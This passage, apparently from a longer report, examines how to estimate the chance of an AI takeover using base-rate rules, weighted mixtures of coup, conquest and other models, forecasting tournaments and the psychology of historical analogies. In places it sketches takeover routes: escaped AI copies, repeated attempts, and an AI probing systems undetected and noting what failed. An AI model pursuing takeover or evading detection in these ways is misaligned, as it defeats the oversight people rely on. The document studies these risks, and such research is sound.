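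Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would capture resources. He gave equal weight to two possibilities. If AI changed the world only as fast as a biological species does, it would capture almost nothing in 50 years. If its pace depended on the amount of computation, it could do as much in that time as humans have done in their whole history. The 5.99 per cent is therefore half of 12 per cent, his estimate of what a newly capable species eventually captures.

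### When nothing has happened yet

No invention has wiped out humanity and no AI has taken over the world, so the observed rate of both is zero. That doesn't prove that either is impossible. Statisticians deal with this by adding imaginary results to the real ones. With s events in n trials, Freitas-Groff used

estimate = (s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

which adds half an event and half a non-event. An older rule, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one of each:

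estimate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For no events in ten trials, the first formula gives 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent, and Laplace's gives 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. Freitas-Groff uses the 4.5 per cent figure as the chance that a new category of threatening invention causes extinction within ten years. He also calculated an upper limit, much like the one for coup-free years in stable democracies. If the true rate were above 1 − 0.01^(1/10), or about 37 per cent, the chance of ten harmless categories in a row would have been less than 1 per cent.

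*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a third rule, which the biologist proposed in 1932. Haldane allowed for the possibility that the event never happens. If we start by giving this a probability of one half, ten trials without the event raise it to 11/12. This leaves a 1/12 probability that the event can happen, in which case Laplace's rule gives it a 1/12 chance on the next trial. The estimate is therefore 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144, or about 0.7 per cent.

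| Rule | No trials yet | No events in 10 trials | No events in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laplace**, (s + 1) / (n + 2) | 50% | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| **Half an event**, (s + 0.5) / (n + 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| **Haldane**, 1 / (n + 2)² | 25% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

After ten uneventful trials, Laplace's estimate is twelve times Haldane's, even though the evidence is the same. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues that Laplace's rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it starts at 50 per cent. It would have given even odds of nuclear war in the first year that two countries had nuclear weapons. The post suggests choosing a more sensible starting probability, from reference classes if possible, and adding M extra imaginary non-events to match:

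estimate = 1 / (n + M + 2)

If the starting chance is 1 per cent a year, M is 98, and ten quiet years reduce the estimate only to 1/110, or 0.9 per cent. The answer then depends largely on the reference class that supplied the 1 per cent, so anyone using the rule still has to choose one.

The unit of trial matters here too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33 per cent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If each year is a trial, it gives 48 per cent. They propose a formula that avoids the choice, in which the chance of at least one event in the next t years, after T years without any, is

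1 − 1 / (1 + t/T)

This gives 50 per cent for the earthquakes. Sevilla and Erdil warn that this estimate is still too high if we have good reason to expect a long wait.

It is unclear whether there have been any trials at all for AI takeover. The chatbots of 2023 couldn't have taken over the world, so the fact that they didn't is almost no evidence about systems that could. Freitas-Groff also mentions that human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find no human extinctions, however high the risk was.

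### A weighted mixture

Someone who finds several of the five models plausible can combine them:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

Each weight w is the probability that a model is the right guide, and the weights sum to 1. Each p is the chance of a lasting takeover if that model is right. Haldane's rule is also a weighted mixture of two models, one in which the event never happens and one in which Laplace's rule applies.

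All the numbers in the next table are invented. They apply to a single attempt in the common scenario.

| Model | Weight | Chance of lasting takeover if the model is right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coup** | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| **Insurgency** | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| **Conquest** | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| **Company** | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| **Invasive species** | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **8.8%** |

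Conquest has the smallest weight but supplies nearly half of the total. If we move ten percentage points of weight from insurgency to conquest, the total rises from 8.8 to 12.6 per cent. If we move the same ten points from insurgency to invasive species, the total stays the same. In general, moving weight d from model A to model B changes the result by

d × (p for B − p for A)

With these numbers, two people could disagree about whether escaped copies are more like insurgents or an invasive species and still arrive at the same probability, though they would prepare different defences. A disagreement about whether takeover resembles conquest would affect the probability much more.

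This kind of analysis partly answers the common complaint that each side picks the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff calls this "reference-class tennis" and replies that we can at least see which classes a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In the table, any estimate above 10 per cent requires giving some weight to conquest.

The mixture leaves out the possibility that none of the five models is right. Suppose we reserve 20 per cent of the weight for a model that nobody has thought of and shrink the other weights in proportion. The five models then contribute 7 percentage points and the unknown one contributes between 0 and 20, so the total could be anywhere from 7 to 27 per cent.

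A mixture also gives the wrong answer when the models describe successive stages of one attempt. If escaped copies had a 30 per cent chance of surviving long enough to grow strong, and then a 20 per cent chance of defeating governments, their chance of doing both would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Averaging the two figures would give 25 per cent, about four times the correct figure.

The weights should change as an attempt unfolds. Suppose that after a month, one coup in ten is still undecided, while all attempts of every other kind are still undecided. If a month passed without a result, the weight on the coup model would fall from 30 per cent to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 per cent. Defenders who had prepared only for a coup would then need a different plan.

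### Repeated attempts

One failed attempt wouldn't rule out others, by different copies, later models or another developer's systems. If each of n attempts has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 per cent and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Freitas-Groff made a similar calculation for AI companies. About 11.1 per cent of the major ones had reported a critical incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people, or caused serious national or global disruption. Assuming the companies were independent, he calculated a 65.4 per cent chance that at least one would have such an incident if their histories ran again. He calls independence an unrealistic simplification, but uses it to show that risk can grow with the number of systems.

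How unrealistic it is matters a great deal. In every row of this table the first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 64% |
| There is an even chance that every attempt has a 10% chance of success and an even chance that none can succeed | 44% |
| All the attempts would succeed or all would fail | 5% |
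| Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a fifth | 22% |
| Each failure raises the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 96% |
| Each failure has an even chance of leading to a shutdown that prevents further attempts | 10% |

The second and third rows show the effect of correlation between attempts. Attempts are correlated because copies of one AI are alike and defenders often use the same software and procedures. If one attempt fails because governments can cut off the AI's electricity, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Correlation lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but an AI that got past one government's defences might also get past many others.

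The next two rows show the effect of learning. After a failed takeover, a developer could study the logs and close the gap the AI used. The AI could also improve, if its copies shared a memory or if later models learned about the failure from their training data. Each side would adapt to the other, so a fixed value of p would soon be out of date.

Defenders can learn from a failed attempt only if they notice it. Officers who fail to seize a palace usually end up in prison or exile, and everyone knows they tried. But an AI might probe a system, fail to get in and go back to its assigned work undetected, perhaps keeping a note of what had gone wrong.

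## How precedents change people's judgements

To estimate the chance of an AI takeover from several models at once, people have to judge which past events it would most resemble. If an irrelevant detail brings one precedent to mind rather than another, it might change their estimate. Psychologists have studied this effect on other topics since the 1980s, and a few have begun to study how people respond to different descriptions of AI.

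### An invented crisis

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported three experiments in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In one, 42 political science students gave advice on an invented crisis in which a large dictatorship threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with reminders of the Second World War, in which the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, refugees fled in railway boxcars, and officials expected a "blitzkrieg". Others read a version that hinted at Vietnam, in which the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall (Rusk was the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War), refugees fled in small boats, and officials expected a "quickstrike".

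Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention than the other students, even though the name of a hall has no bearing on whether to defend a country. They didn't rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the others did, so the cues probably influenced them without their noticing.

In the other two experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players higher when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Their expertise didn't prevent this, at least when they were making quick judgements.

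All three experiments were very small. Even if Gilovich had split the 42 students evenly between two versions, he could have reliably detected only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the direction of his results is more believable than their size.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Larger experiments have tested whether a single metaphor can change people's views on policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked people how an invented city called Addison should reduce crime. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. People who read about a beast were more likely than the others to suggest enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, and less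 likely to suggest reforms to education or the economy.

In the first experiment, only 3 per cent of participants identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the text, while most pointed to the statistics. The metaphor's effect disappeared when it came in the last sentence, or when people instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. Their follow-up paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found that the metaphor also affected people who chose from a list of policies.

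Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments that included a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", for comparison. None of the four, the largest of which had 1,026 participants, showed an effect of the metaphor. In the two that measured opinions before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, so the news that crime was rising seems to have mattered more than the metaphor.

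The table shows the share of people who chose enforcement. In the fourth and fifth rows, people chose what to investigate rather than what to do.

| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2011, metaphor with matching verbs** | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| **2011, one-word metaphor** | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| **2011, synonym task only** | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| **2011, metaphor in first sentence** | 178 | 40% | 22% |
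| **2011, metaphor in last sentence** | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| **Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, original text** | 350 | 52% | 58% |
| **2015, choice of two policies** | 521 | 61% | 53% |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five policies had changed. In 2011, people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. Reclassifying this policy changed the result of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment from a six-point effect in the wrong direction to a five-point effect in the predicted direction.

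The new ratings support this change, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky made it after seeing the results. When they pooled those data with a new experiment of their own, 34.0 per cent of the beast group and 29.6 per cent of the virus group chose enforcement. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. It was statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for sex, age and politics, and in that model the metaphor affected women but had almost no effect on men. The 2011 experiments had found no difference between the sexes.

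The last experiment in the table is better evidence, because it left out neighbourhood watch and offered only police patrols or education reform. The metaphor made a difference of about eight percentage points, less than half as much as in 2011. A common measure of effect size is

w = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of people and χ² measures how far their answers depart from what we would expect if the metaphor made no difference. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. The first experiment in 2011 gives a w of about 0.18, and the last one in 2015 gives 0.09.

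The 2011 paper emphasised that metaphors divided people more than party politics did. But in the 2015 experiment with two policies, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, nearly three times the difference the metaphor made.

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) also had a mixed result. Among 115 people, the expected effect was significant only when the analysis excluded the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to reform and enforcement.

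Meta-analyses of metaphor research also find small average effects that vary widely. Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) call framing powerful in their review, but add that its effects aren't inevitable, because people can reframe an issue for themselves. A single word can probably influence policy preferences, but usually not by much.

### Korea and the Vietnam decisions

A metaphor in a short text influences people less than a war they have lived through. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how three precedents influenced President Lyndon Johnson's advisers in 1965, when the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent large numbers of ground troops to the South.

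| Precedent | What happened | What it suggested about Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| **Munich, 1938** | Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia | Giving way would invite more aggression |
| **Korea, 1950–53** | American-led forces saved South Korea, but China entered the war as they neared its border | Intervention could work if it didn't provoke China |
| **Dien Bien Phu, 1954** | Vietnamese forces besieged and defeated a French garrison | A Western army could lose |

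Sceptics think leaders choose a policy first and then look for a precedent to justify it. Khong replied that officials also used these analogies in private meetings and memos, where they had no public to persuade. He thought Korea was the most influential of the three because it explained both why officials intervened and how. Munich gave them a reason to fight but no reason for restraint. The lesson they drew from Korea was to fight but increase the pressure gradually, to avoid another war with China, and that is roughly what Johnson did.

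The advisers' careers also suggest that some of the analogies came before the policies. Rusk had been responsible for East Asia at the State Department during the Korean War. George Ball, the under secretary of state who argued for withdrawal, had worked as a lawyer for the French government and often cited the French defeat in Vietnam. In October 1964 Ball explained in a long memo why South Vietnam was unlike South Korea, which, for example, had a stable government and had faced an open invasion. His colleagues kept relying on the Korean precedent, and Khong attributes this partly to people's tendency to fit new information into beliefs they already hold.

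This is good evidence that the analogies helped shape the decision rather than only justify it, but it can't show how much they mattered. Even in private meetings, officials had to persuade one another and the president. Johnson also had domestic reasons for restraint, since calling up the reserves could have endangered his social programmes in Congress. And we can't know what his advisers would have recommended in 1965 without the Korean precedent.

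### What courts and governments compare AI to

*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) reviews 55 analogies for AI and argues that they can influence policy at five stages. An analogy can affect what engineers build, which effects researchers study, what reaches the political agenda, how officials frame the problem, and how legislators and judges respond. None of the 55 is a coup, an insurgency, a conquest, a trading company or an invasive species, although the list includes "organism" and "usurper of human decision-making authority".

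The clearest examples are legal, because judges often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer might share some of that protection if a court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but could be liable for its false statements if the court decides that it creates its own content. Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under international law.

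Institutions can also develop around a metaphor. Maas describes how the American military came to treat "cyberspace" as a domain of war, like land or sea, and argues that this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military might have wanted a larger role anyway and found the metaphor convenient. Most of the cases in the review have this problem, which Khong also faced. Lawyers have an even stronger incentive than officials to pick whichever analogy helps their side.

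These cases show that analogies can have legal and political consequences once people adopt them, but they are weaker evidence that analogies change people's minds. They also mostly concern what AI is or how people use it, whereas an analogy for takeover would have to influence beliefs about something that hasn't happened.

### Experiments on descriptions of AI

Many critics worry that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 American participants. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. The articles came in two versions with the same information, one using human terms and one avoiding them. The first said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the second referred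 to the mechanisms behind the models. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

The researchers compared how much opinions changed in the two groups:

effect = (after − before, human terms) − (after − before, other terms)

Bayes factors measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, they favoured the hypothesis of no effect for 12 of the 13 measures of opinion, including the one on whether humans might lose control of AI. The remaining measure, on whether AI will equal human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive too.

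A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a passage comparing its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. They also became less confident in safety testing, though this ratio, called the Bayes factor, was only 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control.

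The result on safety testing is less reliable than it looks, because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading. Comparing two groups who answered the same questions would largely remove this problem, but no group in this experiment read matching articles without the warnings. The comparison with nuclear weapons may have contributed to the change, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of everything else in the articles.

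Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still build up over years of exposure. Their result is also weak evidence about the effect of historical precedents. The conquest of Mexico supplies a story about how a struggle with AI would unfold, while saying that a model "thinks" only describes AI in human terms.

A few experiments come closer by varying what people compare an AI to. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues introduced a chatbot with metaphors that implied low or high competence, such as a toddler or a trained professional. A hidden person wrote all the chatbot's replies without knowing which metaphor the user had seen. After using the chatbot, people rated it more highly if the metaphor had implied low competence. The metaphor affected their judgement by setting expectations that they then compared with their experience. People can't make that comparison for an AI takeover,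 because nobody has experienced one.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 for their own metaphors for AI. They collected nearly 12,000 valid answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less, but this doesn't show that the metaphor caused the distrust, because they may have chosen it because they already distrusted AI.

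No published experiment seems to have randomly given people different historical precedents and then asked them to estimate the chance of an AI takeover. The belief that such precedents change these estimates therefore rests on evidence from other topics.

### Why forecasters disagree about AI

Forecasting studies provide more direct evidence of how knowledgeable people judge AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several months. They could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

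| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| **AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years** | 2.13% | 12% |
| **AI causes human extinction** | 0.38% | 3% |

In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. Neither question measures takeover, since AI systems could rule people without killing them. After months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed about as much as before.

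In a second study in 2023, the institute looked for the reason by spending eight weeks with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important intellectual work by then, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after such AI existed.

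The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. The most useful one they found was an independent evaluation showing that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning whether this had happened would reduce the disagreement by only about 5 per cent.

Base rates seem to explain part of the disagreement, because the two groups were in effect using different reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it would be to kill everyone, and expected strong evidence before giving up that starting point. Worried participants were more inclined to compare advanced AI to a new and more capable species, and thought the sceptics should have to explain why it would be safe.

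Different starting points can keep people apart even if they interpret new evidence in the same way. Suppose one person starts at 0.1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and both see evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by four:

sceptic: 1/999 × 4 = 4/999, or about 0.4 per cent

worried person: 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50 per cent

The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to nearly 50. Raising the sceptic to 20 per cent would take evidence about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if one were not.

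But neither study measured how much of the gap came from base rates. The institute had recruited the two groups partly for their different backgrounds or opinions, so they also differed in knowledge, social circles and temperament. Someone might worry about AI because they think of it as a new species, or choose that comparison because they are already worried. The sceptics also raised specific objections that don't depend on any one precedent, such as that people would probably notice dangerous systems and respond.

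Both groups underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's forecasts on four AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent.

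These results are evidence against relying on slow historical trends to predict AI capabilities, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe. Across all the questions settled by 2025, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not have systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The sceptics in the 2023 study had already accepted that very powerful AI was likely, so its faster arrival needn't change their view of what it would do.

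### Experts with time to think

The forecasters had weeks or months to consider each other's arguments, so they are a better guide to careful judgement than Gilovich's students. Their estimates barely moved, so it seems unlikely that an incidental cue such as a building's name would have changed them much. But we would also expect stable estimates if a precedent had influenced the forecasters years earlier and they had since built their other beliefs around it. Johnson's advisers also had months to think. In June 1965 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo comparing the American position in Vietnam with France's earlier one and concluded that the American position was much stronger.

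Researchers could test whether a precedent can still sway experts who have time to reflect by randomly assigning experts to study different precedents, letting them discuss the question for several weeks, and then asking for their estimates. If the effect were as small as in the 2015 crime experiment, researchers would need about 970 experts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a yes-or-no question. About 260 would be enough if the effect were as large as in the first 2011 experiment.

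## Standards for choosing a precedent

If an irrelevant detail can change which precedent people think of, one remedy is to rely on precedents less. Matthew Barnett, who had earlier criticised Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors, argued for this in 2024. He listed ten comparisons that well-known people had made between AI and things such as an alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and a large corporation. He thought such comparisons give listeners a vivid picture of future AI but hardly any evidence that the picture is accurate.

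### The case for fewer analogies

Barnett distinguished three uses of analogy: explaining an unfamiliar idea, giving someone a mental picture, and offering a case as evidence of a base rate. He did not object to the first two, but thought neither was an argument. He thought the third could be an argument, but a weak one unless the speaker has searched for every relevant case, including those that create the wrong impression.

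Barnett mainly complained that people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which can be charming when young but maul its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He granted that the chimpanzee shows a well-raised animal could turn out dangerous, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

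The choice of animal matters because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to get on with humans, and nobody has done that with chimpanzees. Raising a chimpanzee kindly doesn't remove its inherited traits. So the disagreement is about whether training an AI is more like breeding an animal or raising one. Researchers can investigate that by studying training, but not by learning more about dogs and chimpanzees.

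A commenter replied to Barnett that every forecast relies on some comparison. Barnett had described a future in which AI systems learn from human data, fill roles that people designed and face growing oversight, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The commenter objected that this extrapolation also assumes the future will resemble something familiar, and that an explicit analogy at least lets critics see the assumption. That seems right, but it doesn't make any particular analogy a good one, and Barnett hadn't asked people to give up analogies altogether.

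Another reply was that two things need to be alike only in the respect that matters to the argument. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic waves to waves on a string, even though you can't tie a knot in a magnetic field. On this view, it is pointless to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a dog overall. Barnett agreed that an analogy can make a narrow point, but said that in his experience people on online forums object far more to comparisons with domestic animals than to comparisons with aliens, even though nobody has ever met an alien.

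A third commenter suggested that anyone who offers an analogy also give a rival one and explain which fits better. This would make cherry-picking easier to spot, although a speaker could still choose a weak rival.

### What makes an analogy support its conclusion

Philosophers of science have tried to say when a similarity justifies an inference. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse discussed the comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. She called the features they share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy, and the features they don't share, such as the balls' colours, the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that might or might not carry over, and these are the source of new predictions. Hesse also required that the shared features be causally connected to the predicted one in the familiar case.

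Paul Bartha made that connection the centre of his account in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). In his account, anyone arguing by analogy has to state how the shared features are linked, in the known case, to the feature being inferred. They also need some reason to think the same link could hold in the new case, and there must be no known difference that would break it. A long list of similarities doesn't help if none of them is part of the link. Bartha thought an argument that passes these tests makes its conclusion plausible enough to investigate, but doesn't give it a probability.

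John Norton goes further in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) and denies that any general form of argument justifies an inference. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can expect other samples to do the same, but we can't expect all wax to melt at 91°C because a few samples did. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures. Norton holds that only local facts like these can justify an analogy, too.

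### Can a small force conquer a large society?

Kokotajlo's claim that a small AI could take over the world, because small forces have conquered large societies before, is a good test of these ideas. Hesse's scheme sorts the comparison like this:

| | The conquistadors and an AI that starts with few resources |
|---|---|
| **Positive analogy** | Both are heavily outnumbered, and both face opponents with rivalries to exploit |
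| **Negative analogy** | The AI runs on its opponents' chips and electricity, its opponents built it and can test it, and it can copy itself |
| **Neutral analogy** | Whether enough people would help it, and whether its advantages would be decisive |

The shared features can't support the conclusion by themselves, because de Soto's expedition was also a small force and it failed. Bartha would therefore ask what made the difference when a small force won. Historians have proposed several causes, and each requires something different to be true of AI:

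| Proposed cause | What would have to be true of AI | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|
| **Subordinates obeyed a captured ruler** | Officials would obey a leader whom an AI controlled | Officials notice and turn to a lawful successor |
| **Local allies did most of the fighting** | Governments or firms would help an AI against their rivals | The rivals agree to refuse its help |
| **Better weapons and tactics** | The AI's weapons, hacking or persuasion would defeat much larger forces | Defenders have comparable AI on their side |
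| **Disease disrupted the defenders** | Some disaster would disrupt governments at the right time | No such disaster happens, or governments keep working |

The claim that small forces can conquer large societies leaves out which of these causes was at work. It is closer to Norton's inference about wax than to his inference about bismuth, because societies differ in the features that determine whether a small force can win.

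Norton's approach also suggests looking at the facts directly. Someone worried about a captured leader could find out how orders reach a country's soldiers, who can countermand them, and whether an AI handles the messages. They would then have little need to reason from Atahualpa's capture, though it would still have been useful for suggesting what to check.

Doing without history altogether is harder. For example, whether officers would disobey a suspicious order depends on how people behave under pressure, and the evidence for that comes from earlier crises. But an investigator with a specific question can draw on a much larger record, including hundreds of coups, and doesn't have to find one event that resembles an AI takeover as a whole.

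### Structured analogies and similarity weighting

These criteria describe good arguments, but they don't show whether people who use analogies carefully make better forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this with eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam, and a hostile bid for a telecommunications company. They disguised the conflicts so that experts wouldn't recognise them, then asked them to choose, from a short list, the decision the parties eventually made.

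Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others followed a procedure called structured analogies, in which they listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated how similar each case was, and matched each case's outcome to one of the options. An administrator then used the outcome of the case each expert had rated most similar as the forecast, so experts couldn't list cases and then ignore them.

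Green also asked game theorists to forecast the same conflicts, and had students act them out in assigned roles.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| **Guessing at random** | about 28% |
| **Unaided experts** | 32% |
| **Game theorists** | about a third |
| **Structured analogies** | 46% |
| **Structured analogies, from experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest** | 60% |
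| **Role-play by students** | 62% |

The procedure seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Experts made only about 60 forecasts with it and 96 without, so the true gain could plausibly be between zero and about 30 percentage points. The 60 per cent figure comes from a smaller group, and people with direct experience of similar disputes might have forecast well by any method. Working with colleagues didn't improve accuracy.

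No expert has direct experience of anything close to an AI takeover, so the 46 per cent result is a better guide than the 60 per cent one, and even 46 per cent may be too high. Role-play did best in these tests, but the tests involved people predicting what other people would do. A student playing a misaligned AI might act on human fears and habits that the AI wouldn't have.

Another approach uses all the cases and gives more weight to the closer ones. Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer tested this in a 2012 paper on business forecasting. They asked private equity investors to predict the return on a current deal and then recall similar past deals. The predicted returns tended to be higher than the returns on the past deals, and many investors lowered their predictions after seeing the gap. In a second study of film revenue forecasts, weighting a set of past films by similarity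 gave better forecasts than relying on a single film that came to mind.

If case i had outcome xᵢ and similarity sᵢ, the weighted estimate is

estimate = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose three earlier films made 200, 60 and 40 million dollars, and a forecaster rates their similarity to a new film at 8, 5 and 7 out of 10. Averaging the earnings, weighted by similarity, gives an estimate of 109 million dollars. Someone who thought only of the most similar film would predict 200 million.

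People disagree about how similar each precedent is to AI takeover. The three successful and four failed expeditions in the conquest record give a success rate of 43 per cent if all seven count equally. A forecaster who weights the cases by similarity, rating each success at 9 and each failure at 3, gets 69 per cent. One who reverses the ratings gets 20 per cent. Forecasters should therefore rate similarity before they know the outcomes, but that is hardly possible with Cortés. It would be easier with obscure cases, or if one researcher wrote descriptions that stopped before the ending and another rated them.

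### Likenesses, differences and Alexander's question

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, recommended a simpler routine in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before using a precedent, officials should sort what they believe about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. They should then list the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one.

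One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A new flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and health officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. The government vaccinated over 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. A list of differences between the two cases would have included the fact that the 1976 virus hadn't spread far beyond the base.

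During the planning, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make his colleagues stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. He got no clear answer. Neustadt and May thought officials should always ask what evidence would change their presumptions, and named the question after him.

Nobody seems to have tested their routine the way Green and Armstrong tested their own. It can also fail when someone follows it well, as it did with George Ball's memo on Korea and Vietnam. The lists are more useful to people who want to find out whether a precedent fits than to people who have already decided.

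### Reference class tennis

People who disagree about AI often answer one precedent with another, which Freitas-Groff calls reference-class tennis. They can't settle the disagreement by naming more reference classes.

A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested using the game as a diagnosis. If two people can keep answering each other's precedents with different ones, they are trading analogies, even if they sound statistical. A reference class works only to the extent that both sides accept it. By that standard, Flyvbjerg's rail projects are a good class for a new railway, and there is no comparable class for AI takeover.

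A related test is whether the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to one another. A dozen of last year's Christmas shopping trips easily pass this test as a guide to this year's. Coups since 1950 differ widely, but all of them had human plotters who needed food and sleep, so an AI takeover would differ from any of them more than they differ from each other.

Kokotajlo, whose own essay relies on three precedents, argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that loose vocabulary makes the problem worse. "Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, but he noticed people, including himself, using it for many other things, such as drawing analogies, extending trends, and distrusting ideas that sound weird. He recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method one is using.

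The confusion matters because some of these methods have a better record than others. Good forecasters have often done well by extending a 20-year trend for another five years. Their success is no evidence for picking five dramatic events and declaring AI the sixth, but calling both methods "the outside view" can make the second seem as reliable as the first. One critic of Kokotajlo's post thought he should have asked people to avoid the term for a while, to find out what they were using it for, rather than to abandon it for good. Either way, someone who had to say "I am comparing AI with three conquests" would be easier to question than someone who claimed to be taking the outside view.

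### "AI is different"

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every precedent. *But AI is Different*, an essay from 2026, argues that the case for catastrophic AI risk depends on doing this, and gives three examples:

| Argument from experience | Reply that AI is different |
|---|---|
| People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years | Enslaved people had human goals and limited power |
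| Humans and chimpanzees don't pursue any goal single-mindedly | A sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to |
| AI systems aren't yet improving themselves in a runaway loop | A more capable system would get round today's obstacles |

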